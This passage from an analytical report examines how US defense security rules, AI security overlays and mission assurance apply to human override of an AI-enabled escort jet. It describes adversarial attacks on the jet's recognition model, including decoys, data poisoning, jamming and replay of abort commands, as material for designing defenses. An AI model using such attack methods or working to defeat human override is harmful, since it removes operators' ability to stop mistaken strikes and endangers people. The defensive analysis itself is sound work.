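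The model's developers can do this work while other engineers are still building the jet. They can also rely on the host for some of the model's protection. For example, if the mission computer already prevents unauthorized people from changing files, the developers can take credit for that control instead of building their own.

This route also makes updates easier, because adding a model to an approved system typically does not require a new authorization. The authorizing official has the final say and, according to the guide, should make a new decision if the model changes the level of risk.

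A separate assessment cannot show everything about how the model will behave on the jet. A fix to the mission computer could slow the model down or change the images that reach it. The guide therefore tells engineers to retest the model after they repair flaws in the system it runs on. It also tells officials who want to reuse a model to check that the old evidence applies to the new use. A model that passed on a slow surveillance drone might need further tests before it went into a fighter.

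The guide sets no universal standard for how much evidence is enough, so two authorizing officials could reach different decisions about the same model. A single threshold would be hard to write because missions vary so much, but without one, a supplier cannot be sure in advance that its evidence will satisfy the next official.

The security rules and the weapons directive also have different triggers. Giving the model new targets could require another senior review under the directive, even if the jet's security had barely changed. Replacing the model with one from an unfamiliar supplier that did the same job might mainly raise a security question.

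### The decision to authorize

The authorization package has at least four parts: the security plan, the assessment report, every POA&M and the document that records the decision. The authorizing official can grant an ATO, grant one with conditions, permit testing for a limited period, or refuse. One condition might be that, until the storage lock arrives, the jet flies only from bases where guards can watch it.

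The official may delegate other tasks but not this decision. If the remaining risk is high or very high, the chief information officer of the military department that owns the jet must first review the case and record agreement or disagreement.

An official who accepts the risk of remaining weaknesses must still inform operators of the possible effects. For example, a pilot who knows that an enemy might be able to block the abort command can keep the jet farther from civil air routes or decline to use its autonomous mode.

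The official can downgrade or revoke the authorization at any time. Doing so can keep the jet from flying its next mission, but it cannot stop an attack already under way, so it does not replace an override.

After approval, the system owner and program manager monitor changes to the jet and its surroundings, and the program must review and test its security at least once a year. Under the guide, programs should also watch for AI that departs from its trained behavior and for large volumes of junk data meant to influence the model. Much of this monitoring would probably have to wait until the jet landed and maintainers could download its records. An authorizing official may accept a system without monitoring, but the program must justify this in a POA&M and an exception to policy.

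### The construct that was meant to replace the RMF

In September 2025 the Department of War announced the "implementation" of a Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct (CSRMC), promising "real-time cyber defense at operational speed". MeriTalk reported that the CSRMC replaced the Risk Management Framework (RMF), which Katie Arrington, then performing the duties of chief information officer, had repeatedly vowed to scrap.

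The construct has five phases, and DoD's *Cyber Security Risk Management Construct*, an official chart, matches each of them to steps of the RMF:

- **Design** covers prepare, categorize and select.
- **Build** covers implement, up to the point where the system has an initial operating capability.
- **Test** covers assess, before the system reaches full operating capability.
- **Onboard** covers authorize, and connects the system to automated monitoring.
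- **Operations** covers monitor, with live dashboards and alerts.

Ten tenets accompany the phases. Three concern speed: automation, continuous monitoring and authorization, and DevSecOps (building security checks into the routine work of writing and releasing software). Reciprocity lets one organization reuse another's assessment, and inheritance lets a system rely on controls in shared services. The other five are critical controls, cyber survivability, operationalization (the daily work of detecting and responding to threats), training, and cybersecurity assessments.

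The main promise of continuous authorization is to replace occasional reviews with a constant flow of data. If someone changed the software on the jet's mission computer, an automated alert could tell the official within minutes instead of at the annual review. This would work only if the jet was connected.

According to Breaking Defense's *DoD issues replacement for risk management framework*, the department criticized the old Risk Management Framework (RMF) for relying on "static checklists" and manual work. But the 2022 RMF instruction already required ongoing monitoring and required assessors to automate as much as possible. The criticism therefore applies more to how programs used the RMF than to its written rules.

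Georgianna Shea, chief technologist at a cyber center of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told Breaking Defense that the construct looked like "a rearranging of current processes under a new name". She did not see how it would speed up the process or address weaknesses in the supply chain. She wanted engineers to attack the design itself to find flaws during the first phase, and measurable standards of survivability in the second.

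The official chart supports her on the structure, since all seven RMF steps reappear in order, but it gives a larger role to cybersecurity service providers, the teams that defend the department's networks. They join the program during design, review the system before it connects, and can isolate it if they are not satisfied. During operations, a watch officer from one of these teams can decide to disconnect a system that poses a high risk.

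Shea warned that such a disconnection could remove an important capability at a key moment. For the escort jet, cutting a maintenance link on the ground would do little harm, but cutting the radio link in flight could leave the pilot unable to abort an attack. The chart covers systems connected to the department's information network and does not show whether a watch officer could cut a weapon's control link. A program could reduce the danger by keeping that link separate and agreeing in advance who may shut it down.

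### How far the change has gone

The construct does not appear to have formally replaced the RMF by late 2026. CSIAC's changelog of new and replaced policies has five sets of entries from November 2025 to 3 August 2026, and none lists a replacement for the 2022 instruction or adds the construct as a policy. This is fairly good evidence because they do record other changes, such as a new manual on cyber testing in February 2026. But the editors could have missed a document, or one could have appeared after 3 August.

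Other evidence supports this conclusion. DoD's *Cyber Security Risk Management Construct Strategic Tenets* promises better training for "RMF practitioners", which suggests that the department does not plan to abolish the RMF. The AI tailoring guide, which the September 2026 software instruction still uses, also follows the RMF. GovCIO Media's *New DOW Cyber Construct Aims for ‘Machine-Speed’ Defense*, published after Arrington had left her acting post, described the shift to continuous defense as still to come.

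The construct may also need the older framework to work. Cloud Security Alliance's *Understanding the DoD's New Cyber Security Risk Management Construct (CSRMC)* argues that NIST's division of responsibility among the whole organization, its missions and its individual systems still underlies the new approach. Automated monitoring can detect changes to the jet's software, but someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable and who may accept it.

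A program office seeking approval for the escort jet would therefore be wise to prepare the full package under the 2022 instruction and design the jet's computers to supply the automated data the construct calls for.

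## Do the AI security overlays require a human override?

No AI security overlay requires a human override so far. The Department of Defense's main guide to securing AI never mentions override, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had not finished any of its planned AI overlays by late 2026. The published guidance can help a program protect an override it has already decided to build, but the requirement to build one has to come from elsewhere, mainly Directive 3000.09.

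### The lists in the Pentagon's guide

The appendix of the Department of Defense's AI tailoring guide is the part that most resembles an overlay. It divides an AI system's life into four phases. For each phase, it lists threats, describes in general terms how to counter them, and lists controls and enhancements (numbered additions to a control). Marks beside each entry show whether it suits the model, the "infrastructure layer" that hosts the model, or both. On the escort jet, the mission computer is the infrastructure layer.

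| Phase | Examples of threats | Controls and enhancements |
|---|---|---|
| Design and acquisition | Suppliers' hardware, software, data or models that someone has tampered with | 15 |
| Development | Poisoned training data, unauthorized access, wrong settings | About 200 |
| Deployment and use | Inputs that fool the model, denial of service, copying of the model | About 120 |
| Monitoring | Inputs that fool the model, floods of junk data, queries meant to run up costs | 5 |

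The tables don't match each threat to specific controls. The deployment phase lists 23 threats, followed by one paragraph about protection and a list of controls with about 120 entries. An engineer worried that an enemy will paint a bomber to look like an airliner can find "evasion attacks" among the threats, but has to work out which controls would help. SI-10, which covers checking inputs, is one candidate, but a clear photograph of the painted bomber may pass every check on its format.

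The lists also name controls without setting their values. For example, one entry calls for logging users out after inactivity but doesn't set the number of minutes. Even if the guide listed a control for stopping an attack, a program would still have to decide how quickly the attack must stop.

Programs choose which entries are appropriate and feasible to apply. The guide doesn't apply retroactively to systems already in operation, but the department wants organizations to use it in annual control reviews and when they upgrade a system. If the escort jet had entered service in 2023, its security staff might not have gone through these lists until a later annual review.

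This looseness was deliberate. In 2024 David McKeown, the department's chief information security officer, told Federal News Network that his team's AI overlay was less "prescriptive" than others. He called it "a little bit more vague" about what to look for, "but it's a start". He was probably describing the first version of the guide, from July 2024. The second version, a year later, mainly added controls for assessing models, and programs can still choose among them.

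### Weapons and field devices

The guide has a short entry on weapons, which also covers autonomous vehicles. In addition to the usual steps for authorizing a weapon and its model, programs should consult the department's security requirements for control systems (computers that operate physical equipment), because the department counts weapons as control systems.

The same entry tells personnel to follow Directive 3000.09, which is as close as the guide comes to requiring human control over a weapon. The guide doesn't restate the directive's rules on human judgment or turn any of them into a control that an assessor could check.

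The guide mentions the directive again when it discusses when a model should stop learning. If the jet's model kept training in flight, the pilot might be supervising a different model from the one testers approved. The guide lists training after deployment as a threat, but treats when to stop training as an operational decision.

Edge computing, in which small computers process data near the sensors that collect it, has a separate entry. If the recognition model ran on a ground controller's tablet and recommended targets, and the tablet had its own authorization package, the evidence about the model would go into that package. The entry doesn't mention Directive 3000.09, which probably doesn't cover such a tablet.

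For performance expectations, the department refers programs to the Responsible AI Toolkit, which its Chief Digital and AI Officer publishes, and to the military services' own use cases. The toolkit gives advice on developing models and buying AI, and helps teams assign responsibility for retraining. The guide also expects that officer and the owners of AI systems to set thresholds for monitoring model performance. The security guidance therefore gives no number for how often the jet may mistake an airliner for a bomber.

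### Controls that resemble an override

The guide recommends one control that resembles a human override, PE-10, "Emergency Shutoff", for both the infrastructure layer and the model, during development and after deployment. PE-10 is one of the catalog's physical protections and concerns cutting off electrical power, for instance to a computer room during a fire. Cutting power to the jet's mission computer in flight would stop the recognition model, but it could also stop navigation and leave a missile already in the air without guidance or a way to receive an abort command.

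A program could adapt the idea by giving the recognition model its own processor and power switch, so that the pilot could switch off target recognition while the jet kept flying. That would be a sensible design, but the guide does not require it.

Two other entries could help if the program treated the abort function as a security function, a decision the guide leaves to the program. SI-6 covers verifying that security functions work, which could include testing the jet's abort circuit before every takeoff. SA-8(27), "Human Factored Security", would support a clear abort button and a display that confirms the jet has received the command. The guide recommends SI-6 for both parts of the system in both phases, and SA-8(27) only for models in development.

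Some entries could even hinder a human override. For deployed models, the guide's list includes inactivity logout, repeated authentication and a limit on failed logons. These make sense for someone who maintains the model from a workstation. If engineers applied them to the cockpit without considering the abort button, they could delay the pilot just as an office display lock would. If the jet counted garbled radio messages as failed logons, jamming could lock the pilot out. The program can avoid both problems by tailoring the controls, provided someone notices the problems first.

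### NIST's unfinished overlays

NIST is developing a separate series of AI overlays for use inside and outside government. It published a concept paper in August 2025 under the name Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems. On 20 October 2026 it changed the name to Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems, because an executive order of 29 September told agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The subject is still mostly ordinary AI. The project's web page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, lists five uses:

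- adapting and using generative AI, such as a chatbot;
- using and fine-tuning predictive AI;
- using a single AI agent;
- using several agents together;
- developing AI.

An agent is an AI system that takes actions toward a goal instead of only answering questions. A rule on when a system must wait for a person's approval would naturally belong in the volume on agents, but NIST plans to release that volume last, and its page has no draft of it. NIST therefore has no overlay text yet on how a person should approve or interrupt an agent's actions.

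NIST's work on the overlays is late. NIST first hoped to release a draft for public comment early in fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. In January, NIST (2026) issued an annotated outline that moved the target for the general and predictive AI volumes to the third quarter of that fiscal year, which ended on 30 June. NIST's (2026) slides for a working session in May still showed both volumes in drafting. The project page, last updated in October, offers only the concept paper and the January outline. The outline set a target of 2027 for completing the whole series, if NIST had the resources.

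The predictive AI volume is the closest match for the escort jet, whose model turns sensor data into a label. But the outline's two examples are predicting when equipment will need maintenance and screening job applicants. Mistakes in either can do real harm, but there is usually time to correct them, whereas a pilot may have only seconds to stop a missile.

The NIST outline also assumes a moderate security rating. The jet would probably rate high for integrity and availability, so its program would need to go beyond the overlay's starting point.

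No control proposed in NIST's outline mentions human approval or intervention in its title. The outline includes SI-17, on fail-safe procedures, but not SC-24, on failing in a known state, while the Pentagon's tables include SC-24 but not SI-17. NIST says the outline is incomplete, though, and invited reviewers to suggest controls that don't yet exist in SP 800-53, so a reviewer could still propose one on human intervention.

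NIST describes the overlays as an optional resource, so even a finished one would not automatically bind a weapons program. The Department of Defense takes its required controls from the Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS), so the department or the committee would have to adopt NIST's additions before they became mandatory for the jet.

### A contractor's framework

The framework Schleifer wrote for the contractor MTSI puts more emphasis on people, at least in its structure. Its five main functions are identifying and governing risk, protecting AI, detecting incidents, responding to them, and recovering. It also applies six RMF steps to AI, omitting "prepare", the first step in the department's own process. A checklist helps assessors apply the framework.

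Schleifer lists secure "human-in-the-loop" interfaces under access control, alongside protection of the systems where engineers build AI. On the jet, encrypting the abort command does little good if an enemy can alter the pilot's display so that an airliner looks like a bomber, because the pilot would then have no reason to send it. The framework also has headings for defining human-in-the-loop processes and for logging decisions.

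The part on embedded systems and weapons is only about two pages long, and no heading in the table of contents mentions override. The jet's designers would still have to decide who can use an override, how quickly it must work, what happens under jamming and how to test it.

MTSI published the framework under an open license that lets anyone copy and adapt it, and warned that content produced with AI may contain errors. A program manager could use its headings as a checklist, but couldn't cite it as an official requirement to justify buying a second radio for the abort link.

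### Seven controls for one abort command

The limits of the security controls are easier to see in a single command. Suppose the jet has fired at an airliner that its model labeled as a bomber. The pilot presses the abort button, and the command travels by radio to the jet, which passes it on to the missile. At least seven entries in SP 800-53 bear on that command or on what happens if it fails to arrive:

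| Control | What it could do for the jet | In the guide's development list? | In its deployment list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SC-8, protected transmission | Keeps an enemy from reading or altering the command on the way | Yes | No |
| IA-3, device identity | Lets the jet check that the command comes from a known transmitter | Yes | Yes |
| AC-3(2), dual authorization | Makes two people approve an action | No | No |
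| SC-24, fail in a known state | Puts a failed component in a state that the designers chose | Yes, for models | Yes, for models |
| SI-17, fail-safe procedures | Starts a prepared response to a failure, such as a lost link | No | No |
| CP-12, safe mode | Restricts what the jet may do when it detects set conditions | No | No |
| AU-10, non-repudiation | Provides evidence of who sent the command | Yes | No |

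The jet may still have a control that the table marks "no", because the guide lists priorities for AI, and the jet's baseline or another overlay may already require that control. The deployment list also includes cryptographic protection (SC-13) and session authenticity (SC-23), which provide some of the same protection as SC-8. Together they can help the jet reject an old abort command that an enemy has recorded and replayed.

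IA-3 identifies a device, so it can't show who sent a command. If an intruder had taken over the pilot's aircraft, the jet might accept a false command from a genuine transmitter. AU-10 would help investigators establish afterwards whether the pilot sent the command, but that would be too late to stop the missile. The guide's deployment list contains nothing from the catalog's audit family, although two of its access controls cover auditing user accounts and logging privileged functions. This gap is surprising for weapons, since a fuller record of orders and actions would be important after a wrongful attack.

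Dual authorization is a poor fit for an abort. If a second officer had to agree, the pilot would lose seconds, and an enemy who jammed that officer's link could block the command. Dual authorization suits actions that make the jet more dangerous, such as turning on its autonomous mode or adding a new type of target. A mistaken abort can also lead to deaths, because the jet may fail to stop an enemy that is attacking the aircraft it escorts. But a second approval would not be worth the delay, because the pilot can usually order a new attack after a mistaken abort but cannot undo a missile strike.

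The guide does recommend, in a different entry, CM-5(4), dual authorization for some changes to systems during development. A program could apply this to the files that control the abort function, so that one dishonest or careless engineer could not disable it.

SC-24, SI-17 and CP-12 matter most when the command never arrives. Each leaves the designers a different decision. For SC-24, they choose the state a component enters when it fails. That state must be known but not necessarily safe, since "continue the attack already under way" is as well defined as "hold fire". For SI-17, they prepare a response, such as warning the pilot that the link has failed and turning the jet toward home. For CP-12, they decide which functions remain, perhaps letting the jet fly and navigate but not fire.

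The guide marks SC-24 only for AI models, not for the infrastructure layer. But on the escort jet, the mission computer receives the abort command and controls the weapons. If that computer froze, putting the recognition model into a known state would not stop the missile, so the program should apply SC-24 to the mission computer too.

None of these seven controls can get a command through complete jamming. SC-24, SI-17 and CP-12 can limit the damage by making the jet act safely without the pilot, but this automatic behavior is not a human override.

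### What the controls leave out

Even if all seven controls work perfectly, the pilot could still be too late. Suppose the missile needs 12 seconds to reach the airliner. The pilot takes five seconds to notice that the label is wrong, three to decide, and one to find and press the button. The jet and missile need one more to carry out the command. That makes ten seconds, which leaves two to spare.

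Now suppose the display shows the target's picture four seconds after launch, because the jet sends its radar data first. The total rises to 14 seconds and the missile hits. The encryption, device check and log are the same in both cases, so an assessor who looked only at the seven controls could give both designs the same result.

The controls don't require the pilot's display to show the picture or the missile to have a receiver. They also don't determine whether a pilot who is also flying another aircraft has enough attention left to notice the error. A program has to cover these points in the jet's performance requirements. For instance, it could require the missile to break off within two seconds of the button press in 99 out of 100 tests. The department's ordinary security guidance contains no such figure.

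A good override still needs security controls. A fast abort command that anyone can forge would give an enemy an easy way to defend its own bombers, and pilots might stop trusting it. The program needs to test speed and security together, because each check on a command takes time. A 20-millisecond check hardly matters in a 12-second engagement, but a password prompt could use up all the time available.

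### The 2026 software instruction

DoW's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), a newer instruction in effect since 8 September, gives the guide more force, but in a narrower area than it may seem. The instruction applies to nearly all of the department's software. The main exception is software funded by research and prototype budgets, until it moves into acquisition or operational use.

The instruction cites the guide in a rule about AI tools that help write code. When developing proprietary software, the department's organizations may use only tools that officials have explicitly approved and whose makers met the AI cybersecurity requirements "as defined in" the guide. The rule therefore applies to an AI assistant that writes code for the jet, but it doesn't make the guide's lists compulsory controls for the jet's own recognition model.

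The rule is not completely clear even for coding tools. It treats the guide as a source of defined requirements, but the guide lets its users decide which controls are appropriate, so two officials could disagree about whether the same coding tool meets the standard.

The instruction does require a person to review and approve any change AI makes to code that is critical to security or safety. Suppose an AI assistant shortens the code that handles abort commands and accidentally removes the step that passes them on to the missile. A reviewer should catch the mistake before anyone loads the software onto the jet. All AI-written code must also go through the same or similar security tests as code written by people.

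Developers remain fully accountable for the result. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, took this to suggest that personnel could be "on the hook if things go badly". This accountability gives reviewers a reason to be careful, but not more time or expertise. Reviewing code also doesn't replace testing the whole chain from the button to the missile.

The DoW instruction's section on AI does not require people to be able to stop the finished software while it runs, but a program could use one of the section's rules for this purpose. For each "AI-enabled capability", the department's organizations must define measurable performance benchmarks, check them before deployment and monitor them in operation. The jet's program could make "time from button press to missile breaking off" one of its benchmarks. It could also choose only benchmarks for recognition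 accuracy, because the instruction does not require any benchmark to cover override.

### Should an overlay require an override?

An override control would be much easier to check than "appropriate levels of human judgment", the phrase in Directive 3000.09. It could require the program to name the people who can stop an attack, set a maximum time for stopping it, and test the stop command under jamming. Program staff and assessors already work through controls one by one, and the jet's security records must note any missing control so that the authorizing official can see the gap.

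However, a security assessor may be an expert in encryption but know very little about how pilots behave under stress. NIST designed its overlays to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information, and an override can fail without harming any of these. If the control only required an abort button to exist, an assessor could approve one that nobody can press in time, and the program might then treat the matter as finished.

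McKeown's comments in 2024 somewhat support keeping human override separate from the security overlays, though he was speaking about AI in general, not about overrides on weapons. He told Federal News Network that many concerns about AI "are not cybersecurity" and that they needed "a higher level construct", such as NIST's broader framework for managing AI risk.

As a reasonable compromise, an overlay for armed uncrewed aircraft could protect the abort command, require a safe response to a lost link and exempt the abort button from logons that cause delay. The weapon's own requirements would set the time limit for an abort, and test pilots would check whether people can meet it. The overlay could also require those test results in the authorization package, so that the authorizing official sees them. The department wouldn't need new powers for this, because its organizations may already adjust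 the guide to suit their missions.

Congress has ordered further security rules that could be stricter for contractors. Section 1513 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 directs the department to create a security framework for the AI it acquires and then write it into its contracting rules, according to *CMMC For AI?* (Ferraro, 2026). The risks Ferraro lists include poisoned training data, deliberate tampering and accidental data exposure. The rules could require the supplier of the jet's model to protect its training data and code, but Ferraro does not discuss a pilot's ability to stop the jet.

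## What happens to the mission when the AI, the link or the supplier fails?

The escort jet's job is to protect another aircraft, such as a tanker. The jet can fail to do this if its AI model misclassifies an enemy fighter as an airliner, if an enemy jams its radio, or if the company that trains the model stops supporting it. Mission assurance is the Department of Defense's method for finding such weak points in advance and deciding what to do about them.

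The Department of Defense sets its mission assurance policy in Directive 3020.40, *Mission Assurance (MA)* (2016), and the procedures in Instruction 3020.45, *Mission Assurance Construct* (2018). Their latest known changes date from 2018 and 2022, but both still seem to be in force. CSIAC's policy chart listed the directive in November 2025, and the U.S. Air Force based its March 2026 instruction on the procedures.

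Both documents cover strategic missions, such as carrying out a war plan, and the assets that support them. The Air Force adds that no budget is directly tied to mission assurance. The process may not apply to a single type of jet, but its method is still a good way to examine one.

### Finding what the mission depends on

The process has four parts: identification, assessment, risk management and monitoring.

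Identification starts with the mission, not the equipment. The mission's owner, which for a war plan is a combatant command, breaks the mission into tasks and then into essential capabilities. Each capability has a standard (what is needed and how much) and conditions (such as where and when). For the escort mission, one capability might be "keep four enemy fighters at least 40 kilometers from the tanker, at night, under jamming". The organizations that supply the capability then work out which people, equipment and information it needs.

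The Department of Defense calls an asset "task critical" if losing it would make a strategic mission fail or seriously degrade it. One of these must also be true:

- nothing else can do the asset's job to the required standard;
- it belongs to a group that only works together, such as four locomotives that are all needed to move enough cargo;
- a substitute exists, but using it would cripple another part of the same mission;
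- a workaround exists, but nobody has tested it in operations.

The last test is especially useful for AI. A program office might argue that if the model fails, the pilot can identify targets from the jet's camera pictures. But if no pilot has tried this at night while flying another aircraft, the workaround doesn't count, and the model is still critical.

A simplified list for the escort jet might look like this:

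| Dependency | Possible failure | Possible fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition model | A decoy fools it | The pilot identifies targets from pictures |
| Radio link | An enemy jams it | A second radio on another frequency |
| Supervising pilot | The pilot is too busy or has to leave | Another crewed aircraft takes over |
| Satellite navigation | An enemy sends false signals | Motion sensors inside the jet |
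| Model's supplier | It stops retraining the model | Government engineers retrain their own copy |

The fallbacks on the list can also fail. The pilot needs the radio link to see the jet's pictures, so an enemy who jams the link and shows the model a decoy defeats the first fallback. The second radio therefore protects the mission against both failures, which is a strong argument for buying it.

### Rating the threat and accepting the risk

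Assessors rate the threat to each asset. The threat is "high" if intelligence shows that a near-peer adversary (a rival with similar military power) is actively targeting the asset. It is "significant" if the adversary knows how important the asset is, or if its doctrine or history shows attacks on assets of that type. If an enemy routinely jams drones, the threat to the jet's link would be "significant" even without evidence that the enemy knew of this jet.

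The assessors then look for weaknesses that the threat could exploit. They rate the chance that the asset will fall short of the mission's needs as low, moderate, significant or high.

The owners can remove a weakness, for example by adding the second radio. They can also plan how to carry on after a failure, perhaps by keeping a crewed fighter ready to replace the jet. The department gives the example of storing repair material near a runway so that crews can reopen it quickly. Finally, the appropriate official can accept the risk, but must tell everyone with a stake in the decision. The Secretary of Defense makes this choice for the few assets whose loss could defeat several strategic missions.

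This process is slow compared with how quickly AI models can change. Mission owners repeat the full identification every three years and check the list of critical assets annually. Assessment teams visit the sites that house these assets every three to seven years, depending on their importance, and the department aims to make a final decision on the risk within a year of the visit. If engineers retrained the jet's model every month, it could change a dozen times while officials were still deciding on the risk from an earlier version. Monitoring is supposed to be continuous, but it tracks threats, the status of assets and promised repairs, so the program would need its own check on each new model.

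### Surviving a cyberattack

Weapons have separate requirements for cyber survivability, meaning the ability to keep fighting through a cyberattack. These date to 2015, when the Pentagon's operational testers reported the same serious weaknesses in almost every system they examined. The Joint Staff's *Cyber Survivability Endorsement (CSE) Implementation Guide* (2022) attributes these weaknesses to the way the department wrote its requirements. Programs had to comply with enough security rules to get an authorization to operate, but their contracts did not specify a level of performance under attack.

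The Joint Staff considers the Risk Management Framework necessary but not sufficient. When the department announced an intended replacement in 2025, it also faulted the framework for failing to account for cyber survivability, the journalist Mark Pomerleau reported in *DoD issues replacement for risk management framework*.

A survivable system has to prevent attacks, mitigate the ones that succeed, recover from them and adapt. On the escort jet, prevention could mean rejecting commands from unknown transmitters. If an intruder got into the mission computer, mitigation could mean locking the weapons while the jet keeps flying. Recovery could mean reloading clean software in flight, and adaptation could mean fixing the vulnerability the intruder used before the next mission.

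How demanding the requirements are depends on the type of mission, the skill of the likely attacker, the system's dependence on computers and connections, and the harm that losing it would do. The 2022 guide points out that AI and uncrewed operation could establish early in a program how dependent a system is. The jet would rate high on dependence, since nobody on board can fly it by hand if the computers fail.

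The requirements are weak on measurement because the Joint Staff left each military service to work out how to measure a system's resulting cyber risk. It acknowledged that the existing guides and tools did not give the department a common measure, so two services could reach different results for the same jet. In 2022 the requirements were mandatory only for programs in the joint requirements process, although the Joint Staff recommended them for all programs. The Office of the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering still offers program staff help with applying them on its web page *Operational Resilience in Cyberspace*.

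Steve Pitcher, a senior cyber survivability analyst at the department, said in AFCEA's *Chasing a Moving Cyber Target* that designers must make sure a drone can "operate without the adversary taking it over and using it against you". The more control the radio link gives the pilot, the more an intruder could do with it. A link that carries only an "abort" command lets an intruder stop an attack, but one that carries full manual control could let the intruder aim the jet's missiles.

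### Attacking the mission on paper

The Department of War requires weapons programs to carry out mission-based cyber risk assessments, which examine how an attack would affect the mission as well as the computers. One method is the cyber table top, a kind of war game that the department's *Cyber Table Top Guide* (2026) describes as cheaper than the alternatives.

A leadership team runs the exercise. An operational team plans and carries out a realistic mission on paper, while an opposing team tries to stop it with cyberattacks. Analysts then estimate how likely each attack is to work and how badly it would hurt the mission, and plot it on a five-by-five risk chart.

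For the escort jet, the opposing team might propose recording a real abort command and replaying it just as enemy fighters approach the tanker. The operational team would have to say what the jet would do and how quickly the pilot could order a new attack. If nobody knew, the program would need to test it. The Department of War expects enemies to attack through "radio frequency apertures", the antennas and other openings that let signals into a system, so the abort receiver belongs on the list of possible entry points.

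Nobody hacks the jet in such an exercise, so the results depend on how well the participants know the system. They are most useful for deciding what to test on real equipment. Breaking Defense (2025) reported a more practical plan from David McKeown, the security official who helped develop the AI guidance. Combatant commands would receive a list of risky areas in their weapons, then practice fighting with the affected component removed. An escort exercise with the recognition model switched off would show whether the pilot can identify targets from pictures.

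### The override as a way in

The abort link protects people from a faulty model, but an enemy can disrupt the mission by jamming real commands or forging false ones on that link. Security controls can make forgery harder, but they don't prevent jamming.

The designers therefore have to decide in advance what the jet does when the link fails. They have four main choices:

| Lost-link behavior | If the model is wrong | What the tanker loses | How an enemy could exploit it |
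|---|---|---|---|
| Return to base | The jet does not attack | All protection for the rest of the flight | Jam the link briefly to send the jet home |
| Hold in a set area | The jet does not attack | Protection until the link returns | Keep jamming, or wait for the jet at a predictable place |
| Continue with weapons | The mistaken attack goes ahead | Nothing at first | Jam the link, then show the model a decoy |
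| Continue without weapons | The jet does not attack | The jet's missiles until the link returns | Keep jamming and attack the tanker |

A jet that continues without weapons can't send its radar picture to the pilot while the link is down. But it might still distract the enemy, and it would be in the right place when the link came back, so continuing is a good choice for short interruptions. Returning to base makes more sense if the link stays down and fuel is running low.

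A program can also combine the choices. The jet could hold fire as soon as it loses contact, stay with the tanker for two minutes and then go home. Or it could finish attacks the pilot has already approved but start no new ones. The second rule keeps the model from choosing new targets, but it doesn't help if a wrong label led the pilot to approve a target.

A missile already in the air needs its own rule for losing contact with the jet, because the right response for the missile may not be right for the jet. The missile can either continue toward the target or steer away.

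### What the choice costs

Some invented numbers show how much depends on this decision. Suppose the jet flies 10,000 missions. On 2% of them, the model makes an error that will lead to a mistaken attack unless someone intervenes. The link is up on 70% of missions, and when it is up, the pilot stops 90% of mistaken attacks.

The pilot can stop an error only if the link is up and the abort succeeds, which happens in 0.7 × 0.9, or 63%, of cases. If the jet continues attacking without a link, the share of missions with an uncaught error is:

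0.02 × (1 − 0.63) = 0.0074, or 0.74%

If the jet instead aborts whenever the link is down, the only errors left are those the pilot fails to stop while the link is up:

0.02 × 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.0014, or 0.14%

| Per 10,000 missions (invented figures) | Continue on lost link | Abort on lost link |
|---|---|---|
| Errors the pilot fails to stop with the link up | 14 | 14 |
| Errors that go ahead with the link down | 60 | 0 |
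| Total uncaught errors | 74 | 14 |
| Missions given up because of a lost link | 0 | 3,000 |

Aborting on lost link prevents 60 mistaken attacks but gives up 3,000 missions, or 50 missions for each attack prevented. If the enemy shot down one unprotected tanker in every 100 of those missions, and the jet would have saved them all, aborting would result in the loss of 30 tankers. A commander might accept that loss if the mistaken attacks would hit airliners carrying hundreds of people. Continuing could be the better choice over an ocean with no civil traffic, where the most likely mistake is wasting a missile on a decoy.

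The calculation assumes that errors are equally common with and without a link. In war, they would probably be more common without one, because an enemy skilled enough to jam the jet may also use decoys. If 150 of the 200 errors happen while the link is down, aborting leaves 5 uncaught errors, while continuing leaves 155 instead of 74, because the pilot cannot override the model during the outage. An onboard monitor that works without the link could catch some of the errors made during the outage.

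If an enemy also forges abort commands on 1% of missions, a jet that continues on lost link loses 100 of 10,000 missions to forgery. A jet that aborts on lost link loses about 70 more than before, because it would already have aborted the other 30. If authentication cuts successful forgeries to 0.1% of missions, these losses fall to 10 and about 7.

Authentication is worth having even if it sometimes rejects a real command. If it lowered the pilot's success rate from 90% to 88%, the jet that continues when the link fails would have about 77 uncaught errors instead of 74, but 90 missions would be saved from forgery. Authentication wouldn't recover any of the 3,000 missions that the cautious jet abandons when the link fails. An enemy who knows that jamming sends that jet home has little reason to forge commands, so a link that is harder to jam would help it far more than better authentication.

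### When the supplier is the weak point

The jet also depends on the company that trains its model. The department's mission assurance teams already look for sole suppliers and reliance on foreign suppliers when they assess the most important assets.

The effect of losing a supplier depends on where the model runs. The jet carries its own copy, so the supplier can't stop it in flight unless the software has to check a license or accepts remote commands. The damage would come more slowly, for example if the enemy started using a new decoy and nobody could retrain the model to recognize it. If the pilot's squadron also planned its missions with a model on the supplier's servers, that tool could stop working the same day.

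NSPM-11, the President's June 2026 memorandum, directs agencies to ensure that no company or adversary is able to prevent the use of an AI system that forces depend on, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies can use contract clauses "or other means" to do this.

It is not completely clear what a supplier may do with government approval. In the memorandum, the approval wording directly follows the ban on modification and may apply only to that ban. The White House's official summary, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, also applies "without prior approval" to disabling and degrading. The summary therefore seems to allow a supplier to keep a remote shutdown that the department has approved, but a strict reading of the memorandum would not.

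The rule covers the ability to interfere as well as the act. A contract can forbid a supplier from switching off the jet's model, but the supplier may still be able to do it, and so might a hacker who breaks into the supplier's network. To remove that ability, the department would need technical measures, such as keeping its own copy of the model and controlling the keys that approve updates.

The rule restricts companies and adversaries, so it does not prevent a pilot or commander from overriding the AI. But it removes one possible safeguard. If the supplier discovered that its latest version mistook airliners for bombers, it could not disable the model across the fleet on its own. It would have to warn the department and rely on officials to act. A sensible contract would set a deadline for the warning and name an official who can take the model out of service at any hour.

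A supplier's shutdown switch poses the same problem as the pilot's abort link, but on a larger scale. It could stop a dangerous model on every jet at once, but a mistake, a commercial dispute or a cyberattack could also trigger it and leave every tanker unprotected. The government has good reason not to leave that decision to a company that can't see what the jets are doing.

### Cutting off a supplier

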